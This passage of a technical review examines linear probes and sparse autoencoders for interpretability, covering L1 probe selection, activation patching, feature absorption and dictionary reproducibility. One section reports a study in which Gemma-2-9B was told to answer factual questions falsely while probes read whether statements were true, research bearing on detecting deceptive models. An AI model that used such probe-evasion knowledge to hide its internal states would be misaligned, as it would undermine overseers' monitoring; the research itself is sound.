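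For an L1 probe, the conversion from weights to a pattern should cover every coordinate, not just the selected ones. A probe with ten nonzero weights can have a pattern with thousands of nonzero entries, because a sparse filter can extract a signal that appears almost everywhere. If a probe uses only one of two standardised coordinates with a correlation of 0.98, the pattern's entry for the unused coordinate is 0.98, relative to 1 for the selected one. The pattern can therefore be used to find near-duplicates of the selected coordinates.

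The conversion can go wrong if the probe extracts the signal badly. Suppose a strong L1 penalty keeps only the first coordinate in the example. The probe's output is then s + d, and the pattern is 1 for the first coordinate and 0.8 for the second, so the suppressor appears to carry the concept. Comparing each coordinate's average on positive and negative texts avoids this error, because the difference is zero for the suppressor whatever the penalty. For an unpenalised least-squares probe, the pattern is exactly proportional to this difference, so converting the weights gives no more information than comparing the averages.

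Neither method can separate concepts that occur together. If the French texts in a dataset are also shorter, coordinates that track length will appear in the pattern for French. The pattern also depends on scale, so a coordinate with huge values can dominate it even if it is only weakly related to the concept. Most importantly, the pattern only captures correlations, so it cannot show whether the model uses the signal.

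### Ranking coordinates by their weights

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested whether a model uses the coordinates that have large probe weights. They worked mainly with grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender in a multilingual version of BERT, which has 768 coordinates (which they call neurons) in each layer. One of their rankings of the coordinates used the weights of a linear probe, and another, which they call Probeless, used the difference between class averages.

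The ranking by averages was usually better at finding coordinates that affected the model's output, even though the ranking by weights usually produced better small probes. Antverg and Belinkov tested the effect on output by shifting the top coordinates towards the average of the other class and running the remaining layers. They counted a success when the model predicted the right word with the wrong attribute, such as "made" instead of "makes". For Spanish number in the last layer, the ranking by averages reached 40% success with 80 coordinates, while the ranking by weights reached 23% with 150. For English tense, the success rates were about equal, but the ranking by weights needed about twice as many coordinates. In a second model, XLM-R, the two rankings did about equally well.

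This comparison somewhat favours the ranking by averages. The intervention moves each coordinate in proportion to the difference between its class averages, so ranking by that difference also puts the largest movements first. The top coordinate moved by eight times its difference, which may be far outside its normal range. Still, the experiment shows that the best coordinates for a probe need not be the best for changing what the model does.

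Antverg and Belinkov also warn against judging a ranking by the accuracy of the probe that produced it. In some cases, a more flexible classifier using randomly ranked coordinates was more accurate than a linear probe using the coordinates it had ranked highest, so a fair comparison of two rankings has to use the same classifier for both.

### Detecting machine-written text in BERT

Blicharz and Grunwald's *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* also tests what happens when the selected values change. For each of six text generators, they took 7,500 passages from a public benchmark, half written by people and half by the generator. The 9,216 coordinates come from the marker that BERT places at the start of every text.

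They split the passages into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth. They repeated this for each part with three random seeds, giving the 15 cells. The table compares the dense probe with a restricted probe, a new L2 probe trained only on the stable set, which contains the coordinates that the L1 probe selected in at least 12 cells.

| Generator | Stable coordinates | Mean Jaccard between cells | Accuracy of dense probe | Accuracy of restricted probe |
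|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60 | 0.76 | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| GPT-2 | 60 | 0.67 | 95.9% | 91.3% |
| MPT | 52 | 0.74 | 97.2% | 94.4% |
| Mistral | 45 | 0.72 | 97.1% | 93.4% |
| LLaMA | 48 | 0.76 | 98.6% | 96.0% |
| Cohere | 62 | 0.75 | 90.5% | 86.5% |

A probe restricted to fewer than 1% of the coordinates therefore comes within 1.6 to 4.6 percentage points of the dense probe. The stable set came from all 15 cells, so the texts used to test the restricted probe were also used to choose its coordinates, which may slightly inflate its results. A stricter test held out whole families of generators. Probes on 91 to 125 coordinates selected from the other families were 76.3% to 93.7% accurate on the held-out family, compared with 88.6% to 99.7% for dense probes. This is good evidence that short lists of coordinates can detect machine-written text.

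The evidence that the signal is located in these coordinates is much weaker. Random sets of coordinates did well in the studies of grammaticality and hallucination, but Blicharz and Grunwald do not report how a probe restricted to 50 random coordinates performs. The lists also differ between generators, with Jaccard similarities from 0 to 0.24, so no single short list represents "machine-written" in general.

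Some of the selected coordinates may be suppressors. Blicharz and Grunwald also tested each coordinate on its own and kept those with an AUROC above 0.7 or below 0.3. The Jaccard similarity between these lists and the L1 lists was only 0.05 to 0.19, but this is hard to interpret because some of the lists differ greatly in length. For GPT-4, the similarity implies that about 64 of the 74 coordinates on an average L1 list passed the individual test, compared with about 15 of 85 for GPT-2 and 17 of 72 for Cohere. The rest could be suppressors or weak signals that are useful in combination. The probe's weights were also nearly perpendicular to the difference in class averages, with a cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.14, so the weights are a poor guide to the pattern.

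### How stable was the selection?

Two lists of equal length with a Jaccard similarity of 0.67 to 0.76 share 80% to 86% of their coordinates. This is much better than the results for hallucination neurons, but two features of the design help explain it.

First, the lists came from overlapping data. Two training sets from the same five-way split share three quarters of their passages, and two from different random splits share about 80% on average. Lists from samples with no passages in common would probably agree less.

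Second, Blicharz and Grunwald chose the penalty and the sample size to make the selection stable. From a grid of settings that selected at least 50 coordinates, they took the one with the highest Jaccard similarity for the worst generator. With the same 7,500 passages but a penalty ten times weaker, the similarity fell to between 0.44 and 0.54. With the chosen penalty but only 2,000 passages, it was between 0.46 and 0.62. Tuning for stability is legitimate, and arguably better than tuning only for accuracy, but the reported similarity is the best result of a search, so other L1 probes should not be expected to match it.

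The grid also exaggerates the benefit of more data, because larger samples overlap more. The pool held only about 10,000 passages per generator, so two random samples of 7,500 share about 75% of their passages, while two samples of 2,000 share about 20%.

### What swapping the values tests

To test whether the selected coordinates matter, Blicharz and Grunwald took a human-written passage, replaced its values on those coordinates with those from a machine-written passage of the same type (both news articles, for example), and checked whether the dense probe's classification changed from human to machine. They used the full L1 list from each cell, 53 to 92 coordinates, instead of the stable set. In a separate test, they replaced the same coordinates with their training averages and measured how much accuracy fell.

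| Generator | Verdicts flipped by swapping selected coordinates | Verdicts flipped by swapping random coordinates | Accuracy lost when averages replace selected values (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.23% | 0.08% | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 | 3.13% | 0.32% | 0.11 |
| MPT | 1.52% | 0.14% | 0.05 |
| Mistral | 1.73% | 0.12% | 0.10 |
| LLaMA | 1.07% | 0.11% | 0.11 |
| Cohere | 8.15% | 0.79% | 1.06 |

Putting machine values into the selected coordinates of human-written passages flipped 10 to 16 times as many of the probe's verdicts as doing the same with random coordinates. The reverse swap flipped 0.65% to 5.74% of verdicts, 7 to 12 times the random rate. Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the selected coordinates are causally sufficient to drive the probe's predictions, and that the signal is also spread redundantly over the other coordinates.

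However, the swaps never run through BERT. They edit stored activations and pass the result to the dense probe, whose response is simple arithmetic:

new log-odds = old log-odds + Σⱼ wⱼ (donor valueⱼ − original valueⱼ)

In one example, swapping 62 coordinates raised the dense probe's probability that a human-written news article was machine-written from 0.007 to 0.654, a change of about 5.6 in the log-odds. This change is a sum over the swapped coordinates, so anyone with the dense probe's weights and the two stored vectors could calculate it without running BERT. The experiment shows that the dense probe relies more on the selected coordinates than on random ones, which is unsurprising because the L1 probe selected them for separating the same classes. A second set of coordinates, selected by an L1 probe after removing the first set, would be a harder comparison than random ones.

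The edited vector may also be one that BERT could never produce. In a real run, a change at layer 3 would alter layers 4 to 12, but here the later layers keep their old values.

BERT doesn't itself detect machine-written text, so it is unclear what it would mean for BERT to use these coordinates to do so. Its developers trained it mainly to fill in missing words, and only the probe classifies the text. An experiment inside BERT could at most show whether the coordinates affect its word predictions. Coordinates taken from the start marker's vector after the last layer cannot affect these predictions, because BERT predicts each missing word from the vector at that word's own position. For the four generators trained to follow instructions, 30% to 36% of the stable coordinates are in that layer.

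### Sufficiency, necessity and redundancy

Activation patching replaces activations in a running model with activations from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain how it can test whether activations are sufficient or necessary for an answer. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Copying some activations from this run into a run on "The Louvre is in" tests whether they are sufficient to produce the answer "Rome". Copying activations from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run tests whether the ones they replace are necessary for that answer.

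The two tests, restoring a unit and removing it, can give opposite results. If a model needs both units A and B to produce an output, removing either one breaks the output, but restoring only one does not recover it. If either unit is enough, restoring one recovers the output, but removing one has no effect because the other is still there. Because of this redundancy, a removal that has no effect does not show that the unit is unused.

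The BERT results look like redundancy, since swapping had some effect and averaging had almost none, except for Cohere. But the swaps changed only about 1% to 8% of verdicts, which is weak evidence that the selected coordinates are sufficient. Averaging is also a weaker test than swapping. With equal numbers of human and machine passages, a coordinate's overall average lies halfway between its two class averages, so replacing a value with that average moves the probe's log-odds only half as far, on average, as replacing it with a value from the other class. The swapped-in values also vary from passage to passage, which pushes some passages over the decision boundary by chance. Part of the difference between the results would therefore appear even without redundancy.

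Antverg and Belinkov found a similar difference in a running model. Setting 50 coordinates for Spanish gender to zero caused errors in 1% of predictions, while shifting the same 50 towards the other gender caused errors in 49%. In 37%, the model predicted the right word with the wrong gender. The model therefore responded to those coordinates, even though zeroing them had little effect.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) proposes fitting a new probe after removing a concept from a model's activations, to check whether the concept is gone. Suppose a model stores the same yes-or-no value y in two coordinates, and a probe reads only the first. Setting the first to zero disables that probe, but a new probe can read y from the second just as accurately. The model's performance collapses if its later layers read the first coordinate and doesn't change if they read the second. Neither result shows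 whether the model needs y, because y was never removed. L1 probes are especially prone to this problem because they often leave out near-duplicates of the units they select.

Jiang then removed directions one after another, refitting each time, until no linear probe did better than chance or a limit was reached. In one model, Pythia-160M fine-tuned to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, removing a single direction had little effect. Removing 256 of 768 directions reduced accuracy above chance by 71%, compared with 2.4% for 256 random directions. The result from removing a single direction was therefore misleading. But results varied widely between training runs, and at this size most removals were incomplete. The method also removes only what a linear probe can read, and a model might store the value in another form.

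### What an intervention inside the model adds

When researchers change a coordinate during the model's run, the later layers respond to it, which arithmetic on stored activations cannot capture. They may ignore the change, amplify it or compensate for it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe cases in which backup components take over when researchers disable the usual ones, making up about 70% of the lost effect in one study. The outcome is also the model's own behaviour, such as the word it predicts, instead of a probe's verdict. (The interventions on hallucination neurons were of this kind, with mixed results.)

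Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the two outcomes directly. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual true-or-false questions incorrectly, and used a linear probe to read from its activations whether a statement is true. They broke the activations into the 16,384 latents of a sparse autoencoder and removed 16 latents at a time while the model ran.

| Latents removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
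|---|---|---|
| The 16 most aligned with the probe's weights | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 that ranked high for both the probe and the model's answer | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 chosen by their contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 random latents | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The latents most aligned with the probe's weights changed the probe's score about three times as much as the shared ones, but flipped half as many answers. A test that measured only the probe's score would therefore have wrongly ranked the aligned latents as having more effect on the answers. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a similar result in two smaller models, where the features that produce a probe's score mostly differ from those that drive the generated text.

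The probe was still useful for finding latents that mattered. The most effective set came from an L1-penalised selection based on both how active each latent was and how well it aligned with the probe. A strongly aligned latent that is almost never active contributes little, and this can't be seen from its weight alone. Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction did affect the model.

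When Tiwari and colleagues removed the shared latents on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flipped answers went from "True" to "False", and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. The latents clearly influenced the model's choice between the two words, but this doesn't prove that they represent which statements are true, because a general push towards "True" could also explain the result.

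## Do sparse feature dictionaries escape the problem?

Sparse feature dictionaries only partly escape the problem. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces a model's coordinates with latents learned without labels, so a probe's list no longer depends on the arbitrary axes of the residual stream. But correlation still causes problems. When dictionary directions are similar, several combinations of latents can explain the same activation almost equally well. When two latents are active on the same texts, an L1 probe selects between them as arbitrarily as it does between neurons. Two training runs on the same data can also produce dictionaries that share fewer than half of their latents.

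### How an SAE works

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, describe a simple version. An encoder turns an activation x into a code c, which has one value per latent, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

c = ReLU( Mx + b )

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each f is a latent's direction in activation space. Training adjusts the directions and the encoder to minimise

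‖x − x̂‖² + α ( |c₁| + |c₂| + … )

The squared error favours accurate reconstruction, and the L1 penalty favours codes with few active latents. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise training could double a direction's length and halve the corresponding latent's value, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Many recent SAEs use another sparsity rule. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only the k largest values in each code, setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the same kind of limit to a whole batch of activations, so some activations can use more latents than others.

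### Two uses of the L1 penalty

An L1 probe and an SAE with an L1 penalty both produce sparse results. The probe penalises a single set of weights, which it uses for all the labelled texts. The SAE instead penalises each activation's code separately, so different activations can use different latents.

With a fixed dictionary, finding the best code h for an activation x is itself a Lasso problem, called sparse coding. The best code minimises ½‖x − Dh‖² + λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + …), where D holds the dictionary directions.

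| | L1 probe | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The labels of many texts | The coordinates of one activation |
| Predictors | Coordinates or latents | Dictionary directions |
| Observations | Texts | Coordinates |
| Number of fits | One per concept | One per activation |
| Needs labels | Yes | No |

Expressing an activation with 768 coordinates as a sparse combination of 16,384 dictionary directions is a regression with 768 observations and 16,384 predictors. Everything that makes the Lasso's selection unreliable can therefore recur for every token.

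An SAE only approximates the solution to this problem, because its encoder computes each latent's value in one pass, without accounting for what the other latents already explain. Suppose two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and the activation is exactly the first direction. With λ = 0.1, the Lasso gives the first latent 0.9. The remaining error is 0.1 times the first direction. Its dot product with the second direction is 0.06, which is below λ, so the second latent stays at zero. An encoder that takes the dot product with each direction and subtracts 0.1 gives 0.9 and 0.5, wrongly activating the second latent. It could avoid this by detecting the second latent with a vector perpendicular to the first direction. But with 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, no vector can be perpendicular to all the others.

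*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting error on artificial activations with a known dictionary of 3,072 directions, about 60 of them active at a time. An SAE with an L1 penalty learned directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true ones, but its codes had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true codes. Solving the Lasso for each activation with the same learned dictionary raised the correlation to 0.98. With 12,288 true directions, the SAE learned a poor dictionary, and solving the Lasso barely helped.

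### Similar directions make codes ambiguous

The coherence of a dictionary, μ, is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its directions. A classical result from Donoho and Elad (2003) guarantees that a code with k active directions is the only one that sparse which gives its activation, and that L1 minimisation finds it when there is no noise, if

k < ( 1 + 1/μ ) / 2

With μ = 0.1 the right-hand side is 5.5, so the guarantee covers at most 5 active directions.

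The uniqueness part has a short proof. Two different codes can give the same activation only if some of the directions they use cancel each other out. If m directions cancel, each of the other m − 1 can offset at most a share μ of the one with the largest weight, so (m − 1)μ must be at least 1. With μ = 0.1, this takes at least 11 directions, but two codes with five active directions each have at most 10 between them. In general, codes with k active directions are unique if μ is below 1/(2k − 1), which is the same limit on correlations that Zhao and Yu found sufficient for the Lasso to select the right features.

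Real dictionaries are far outside this guarantee. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M. The two most similar directions in these SAEs had a cosine similarity of 0.99. At that level the guarantee covers only one active direction, but the SAEs used 16 to 128.

However, the guarantee covers the worst case, and recovery can work well beyond it. The 3,072 random directions in the experiment by Choi and colleagues would typically have a coherence of about 0.19, which guarantees recovery with only up to three active directions, yet the Lasso did well with about 60. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that recovering 100 active concepts out of a million takes about 920 coordinates with nonlinear methods such as the Lasso and about 20,000 with linear ones.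 These figures leave out unknown constants, but they show why sparse coding appeals to people who think models use superposition heavily.

### Latents that are active together

Latents with similar directions can be almost uncorrelated. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) examines how often such latents were active on the same tokens in Pythia-70M. Among latents that reappeared in other training runs, the median correlation with the nearest neighbour in the same dictionary was at most 0.03, so these neighbours are not interchangeable inputs for a probe.

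Conversely, latents with perpendicular directions can be active on the same texts. Suppose a fifth of the passages in a dataset are French, and one latent responds to French articles and another to French verb endings. Each is active somewhere in 95% of the French passages, independently of the other. Neither is active in passages that aren't French. If the probe's inputs record whether each latent was active in a passage, the two inputs correlate at 0.94, so an L1 probe for French may select either one or both. The SAE's sparsity rule doesn't prevent this, because it limits how many latents are active on each token, not whether they are active in the same passages.

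### Splitting and absorption

The latents may not match the concepts a person has in mind. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for latents that represent a word's first letter in published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. One dictionary had two latents for words starting with L, one for capitals and one for lower case. This is called feature splitting, and it does little harm as long as a probe can include both latents.

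Absorption is harder to notice. In another dictionary, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on the word "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to a probe for "starts with S" as the main latent's, but it was about five times as active on this word, so it contributed a similar amount of the concept. Switching off latent 1085 greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter, but had no significant effect when the team first removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe. The model was therefore using the information that "short" starts with S, even though the main latent for that concept was inactive.

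This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Let w₁ and w₂ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short". With a latent for each, the word "short" needs both at a value of 1, for a penalty of 2. If the second latent's direction points along w₁ + w₂ instead, that latent alone can rebuild the activation with a value of √2, the length of the sum. The penalty falls to 1.41 with no loss of accuracy. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on artificial data in which one feature was active 25% of the time and another 5%, only ever together with the first. The SAE learned the absorbed version. When the same features occurred independently, it recovered all of them correctly.

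*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrower categories is "none of the others". The latent for "starts with S" represents "starts with S but has no latent of its own". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that average absorption rates across a large set of dictionaries reached about 0.35, and were higher in wider and sparser ones.

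A strong sparsity penalty can also merge narrow concepts into a broad one. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) consider a family of concepts, such as fruit (apple, banana, pear), and a penalty of λ for each active latent. If k members are present, separate latents add kλ to the loss. A single shared latent adds λ plus a reconstruction error of α² per member, so it gives a lower loss when λ > α²k/(k − 1). On artificial data, this formula predicted the λ at which the shared latent took over to within 15% in all 30 settings tested.

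Absorption splits one concept between a main latent and many latents for exceptions, so an L1 probe on latents for "starts with S" would need latent 6510, latent 1085 and a latent for every other absorbed word. Each exception is rare, so its gradient is small and a strong penalty will leave it out. An auditor would then see a single, convincing entry and have no reason to suspect that the probe misses "short". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, warns against treating an inactive latent as a sign that the information is absent.

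### Do two training runs find the same latents?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximise overall similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if both pairings agreed and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both. Fewer than half of the latents met this strict rule.

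Later studies used different measures and got higher figures. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) averaged the similarity of paired decoder directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) and Lim and colleagues counted how often a latent had any similar decoder direction in other runs.

| Study | Model and latents | Runs | Measure of agreement | Result |
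|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | 2 | Shared by the strict rule | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 | 2 | Shared by the strict rule | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 | 3 | Average cosine similarity of pairs | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | 96 | Similarity of 0.7 or more in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
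| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 | 3 | Similarity of 0.7 or more in both other runs | 64% |

The average of 0.80 is consistent with the lower percentages, since a dictionary in which 60% of latents match at 0.98 and the rest at 0.53 would also average 0.80. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the most consistent dictionaries, so their figure shows what is achievable more than what is typical. Latents that were rarely active had an average similarity of only 0.51 between runs, against 0.96 for the most active ones, which is a problem for anyone probing for a rare concept.

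A dictionary that is too wide brings back the problem of near-duplicates. Song and colleagues trained an SAE with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 true features. Each run's dictionary had a similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but the runs had a similarity of only 0.77 to each other. Several latents could represent the same feature about equally well, and different runs learned different ones.

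Researchers disagree about whether an L1 penalty or TopK produces more reproducible dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an L1 penalty. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, with about 60 active latents per token, 81% of latents were stable with an L1 penalty and 52% with TopK, but the L1 version explained less of the variance in the activations (83% against 89%). Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent, partly because their L1 dictionaries had more latents that were hardly ever active, which lowered the average. So the ranking depends on how a study treats rare latents and how it tunes each type of SAE.

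### What varies between runs

Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 10% of the latents in their TopK SAEs reappeared in at most 5% of other runs. These unstable latents spanned much the same subspace from run to run, so they were not simply noise, but their individual directions changed. An artificial example shows how this can happen. When 20 true features lay in one two-dimensional plane, SAEs found the plane but divided it up differently each time. A latent from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while latents for features outside it nearly always did.

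Removing unstable latents harmed the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their lower activity. More training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Good performance does not show that a dictionary is reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on 5 million to 500 million tokens. The SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the largest SAE, and its single latents detected concepts about as well. But only 2% of its latents strictly matched those of the largest SAE, compared with 29% for the SAE trained on 50 million tokens.

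Lim and colleagues used six statistics from a single run to predict which latents would reappear, with an AUROC of 0.87. This gives people who have only one dictionary an easy way to spot latents that may not reappear. The best single predictor was a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours. Latents with higher similarity were more likely to reappear, which surprised the team. Accidental matches are unlikely to explain this result, even though these latents might have more chances of them, because the matched pairs were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

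### Dead latents

Chaudhry and colleagues argue that similar directions also cause what they call feature starvation, where many latents are never active. When directions are similar, a small change in an activation can greatly change its best sparse code, and such an unstable mapping is hard for a one-pass encoder to learn. A latent whose input to the ReLU is always negative gets no gradient, so it stays inactive.

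In experiments with artificial dictionaries of 1,024 directions, all the SAEs worked reasonably well when the directions were independent. When the directions had an expected similarity of 0.9, about 98% of the latents in a TopK SAE were dead. The proposed repair combines an L2 penalty with an L1 penalty that is weaker for latents that are often active. It reduced the share of dead latents to 41%.

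| Model, with about 32 active latents | SAE | Dead latents | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | TopK | 13.9% | 76% |
| Pythia 70M | Repaired | 1.3% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TopK | 88.0% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Repaired | 55.4% | 20% |

On the larger model, the repair cut explained variance by more than half. On Pythia 70M, with about 16 active latents, it also left 6.6% of latents dead, compared with 2.3% for TopK. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TopK, because developers normally train it with an extra loss that revives dead latents, and Chaudhry and colleagues left this loss out for every method. TopK also has no L1 penalty, so its dead latents are only indirect evidence for a theory about L1. The experiment with artificial dictionaries is better evidence that similar directions cause the problem, because it varied the similarity while keeping sparsity and noise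 fixed.

### New combinations of concepts

A dictionary is meant to separate concepts, so its codes should still work when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data. In a simple version with three concepts, the training data contains the first with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third, which is the only combination in the test data. A classifier that should detect the first concept can do well in training by relying on signs of the second.

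Sparse coding with the true dictionary classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly, even with 10,000 concepts, so the task is solvable. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the raw activations. To find out why, the team kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with an exact Lasso solution for each activation. This made little difference, because many of the learned directions were wrong. More training data didn't close the gap either.

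They also tried learning the dictionary by sparse coding, alternating between solving the Lasso for each activation and updating the directions. With up to 500 concepts, this classified 92% of new combinations correctly, against 83% for a linear probe on the activations. With 5,000 concepts, the learned directions had an average similarity of only about 0.25 to the true ones, and the advantage disappeared. The method also brought small gains in ordinary classification on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. However, no public dataset withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so whether real SAEs fail in this way is still untested.

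### More consistent dictionaries

Gerasimov and colleagues found one way to make dictionaries more reproducible. They pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained the result. The new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. The drawback is that this method requires training several SAEs.

Choi and colleagues developed a method for learning a consistent dictionary in a single run. Like Barin-Pacela and colleagues, they drop the encoder and solve a Lasso for each activation, but add two steps. After the Lasso has selected the active directions, they refit the values without the penalty to remove shrinkage, as one can with an L1 probe. They also penalise directions that are active for the same input and too similar to each other. On artificial data, the method recovered the dictionary almost perfectly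 in all 16 settings, including some with 12,288 directions. Sparse coding can therefore learn a large dictionary, at least when the data really are sparse sums of directions.

They then compared it with six kinds of SAE on two vision models and two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, at three dictionary widths and three sparsity levels. Across these 36 configurations, paired directions from different runs had an average similarity of 0.84, and the corresponding codes had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of the six SAEs, but only 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best SAE on each measure. Most of the improvement over the best SAEs is therefore in the codes, which a probe on latents uses.

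On Pythia-160M, sparse coding without the extra steps left 9,767 of 12,288 directions unused, and the similarity between runs was 0.29. Adding refitting raised the similarity to 0.84 but left 3,191 near-duplicates. With both extra steps, the similarity was 0.81 and there were no duplicates. A dictionary can therefore score high on consistency and still be redundant, and redundancy makes an L1 probe's choice of directions arbitrary.

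The method takes more computation than an ordinary SAE, and nobody has shown that it works on models with billions of parameters. It also doesn't settle how finely to divide concepts. A small dictionary for Pythia-160M had a single direction for plants, while a larger one had separate directions for plant species, cultivation and flowers. Two people who choose different dictionary sizes will get different lists of concepts, even if each list is perfectly reproducible.

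### The case for dictionaries

Despite these problems, dictionaries have advantages over neurons and residual-stream coordinates. The most basic is that the SAE's objective does not depend on the axes, because rotating all the activations and dictionary directions together changes neither the reconstruction error nor the sizes of the codes. An L1 probe on latents can therefore identify a concept with a short list of latents, even when the concept is spread over every coordinate of the residual stream, if the dictionary has a direction for it.

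An SAE also learns its directions without the probe's labels. If the French texts in a probing dataset happen to be short, a dense probe may learn a direction that partly tracks length. The SAE learns its directions from a large, general collection of text, so this coincidence cannot affect them. It can still affect which latents the L1 probe selects, but a latent that tracks length would appear separately in the list of selected latents, where an auditor could notice and remove it.

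There is some evidence that these directions reflect the model and are useful for tasks that nobody had in mind during training. Cunningham and colleagues studied how Pythia-410M completes sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to". Changing the answer took fewer edits along dictionary directions than along principal components. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and almost none of the latents were stable across runs. The stable latents in the trained GPT-2 must therefore come partly from what the model has learned.

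Finally, a single dictionary serves every concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that such a reusable vocabulary can support exploration beyond any one prediction task. If probes for fraud and for cyberattacks both select the same latent, an auditor can ask whether it represents something they have in common, such as requests for passwords. Developers can also publish a dictionary so that everyone works with the same latents. This makes a probe's list of latents easy to check but ties the list to that dictionary. At the rate Gerasimov and colleagues found for TopK, only about half of the latents would have a close match in nearly every other training run.

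## Which detects concepts better, a probe on raw activations or on dictionary latents?

A dense probe on raw activations usually detects concepts more accurately than an L1 probe on SAE latents. However, this does not settle which input an L1 probe should read, because the comparison changes the penalty as well as the input. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on 113 tasks but tested only two of the four combinations:

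| | Raw activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | Tested, as a baseline | Not tested |
| L1 penalty | Not tested | Tested |

The study compared a dense probe on raw activations with a sparse probe on latents. These differ in both sparsity and input, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Comparing dense and sparse probes on the same input would show how much accuracy is lost by using a short list. Comparing sparse probes on the two inputs would show whether latents make a better short list than raw coordinates. The results support dense probes, but the study did not test an L1 probe on raw activations.

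### How the 113 tasks worked

Each task was a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Kantamneni and colleagues took the activation at the last token of each text from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the layer where their baselines did best. They trained five kinds of classifier on these activations: a dense logistic probe, a logistic regression on principal components, a nearest-neighbour classifier, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The dense logistic probe was the most accurate more often than any other.

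On latents, the team trained only L1 logistic regression, and they gave it just 16 or 128 latents from a dictionary of between 16,000 and 1 million. They chose the latents with the largest difference between their averages on positive and negative texts. They then tried ten penalty strengths spanning ten powers of ten and kept whichever did best on validation texts, so on some tasks the penalty may have removed few latents or none. Most of the selection therefore came from the difference in means, which does not filter out near-duplicates, whereas an L1 penalty tends to.

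Probes that used more latents were more accurate on almost every task. SAEs that allow more latents to be active at once also gave better probes. An auditor who wants a short list of rarely active latents therefore loses some accuracy.

### Does adding SAE probes improve the best choice?

Someone building a detector can try several methods and keep the best, so a new method is useful only if it improves that final choice. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes this way, in what they call the "quiver of arrows" test. For each task, they picked the baseline with the highest AUROC on validation texts and recorded its AUROC on separate test texts. They then added the SAE probes to the candidates, picked again, and calculated the change in test AUROC.

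Suppose the best baseline has an AUROC of 0.91 on the validation texts and 0.90 on the test texts, while an SAE probe has 0.92 and 0.89. Adding the SAE probe to the candidates changes the choice and lowers the test AUROC by 0.01. If the SAE probe had only 0.90 on the validation texts, the baseline would still be chosen and the test AUROC would not change. The rule stops researchers from choosing a probe by its test score, which they could not do when building a real detector.

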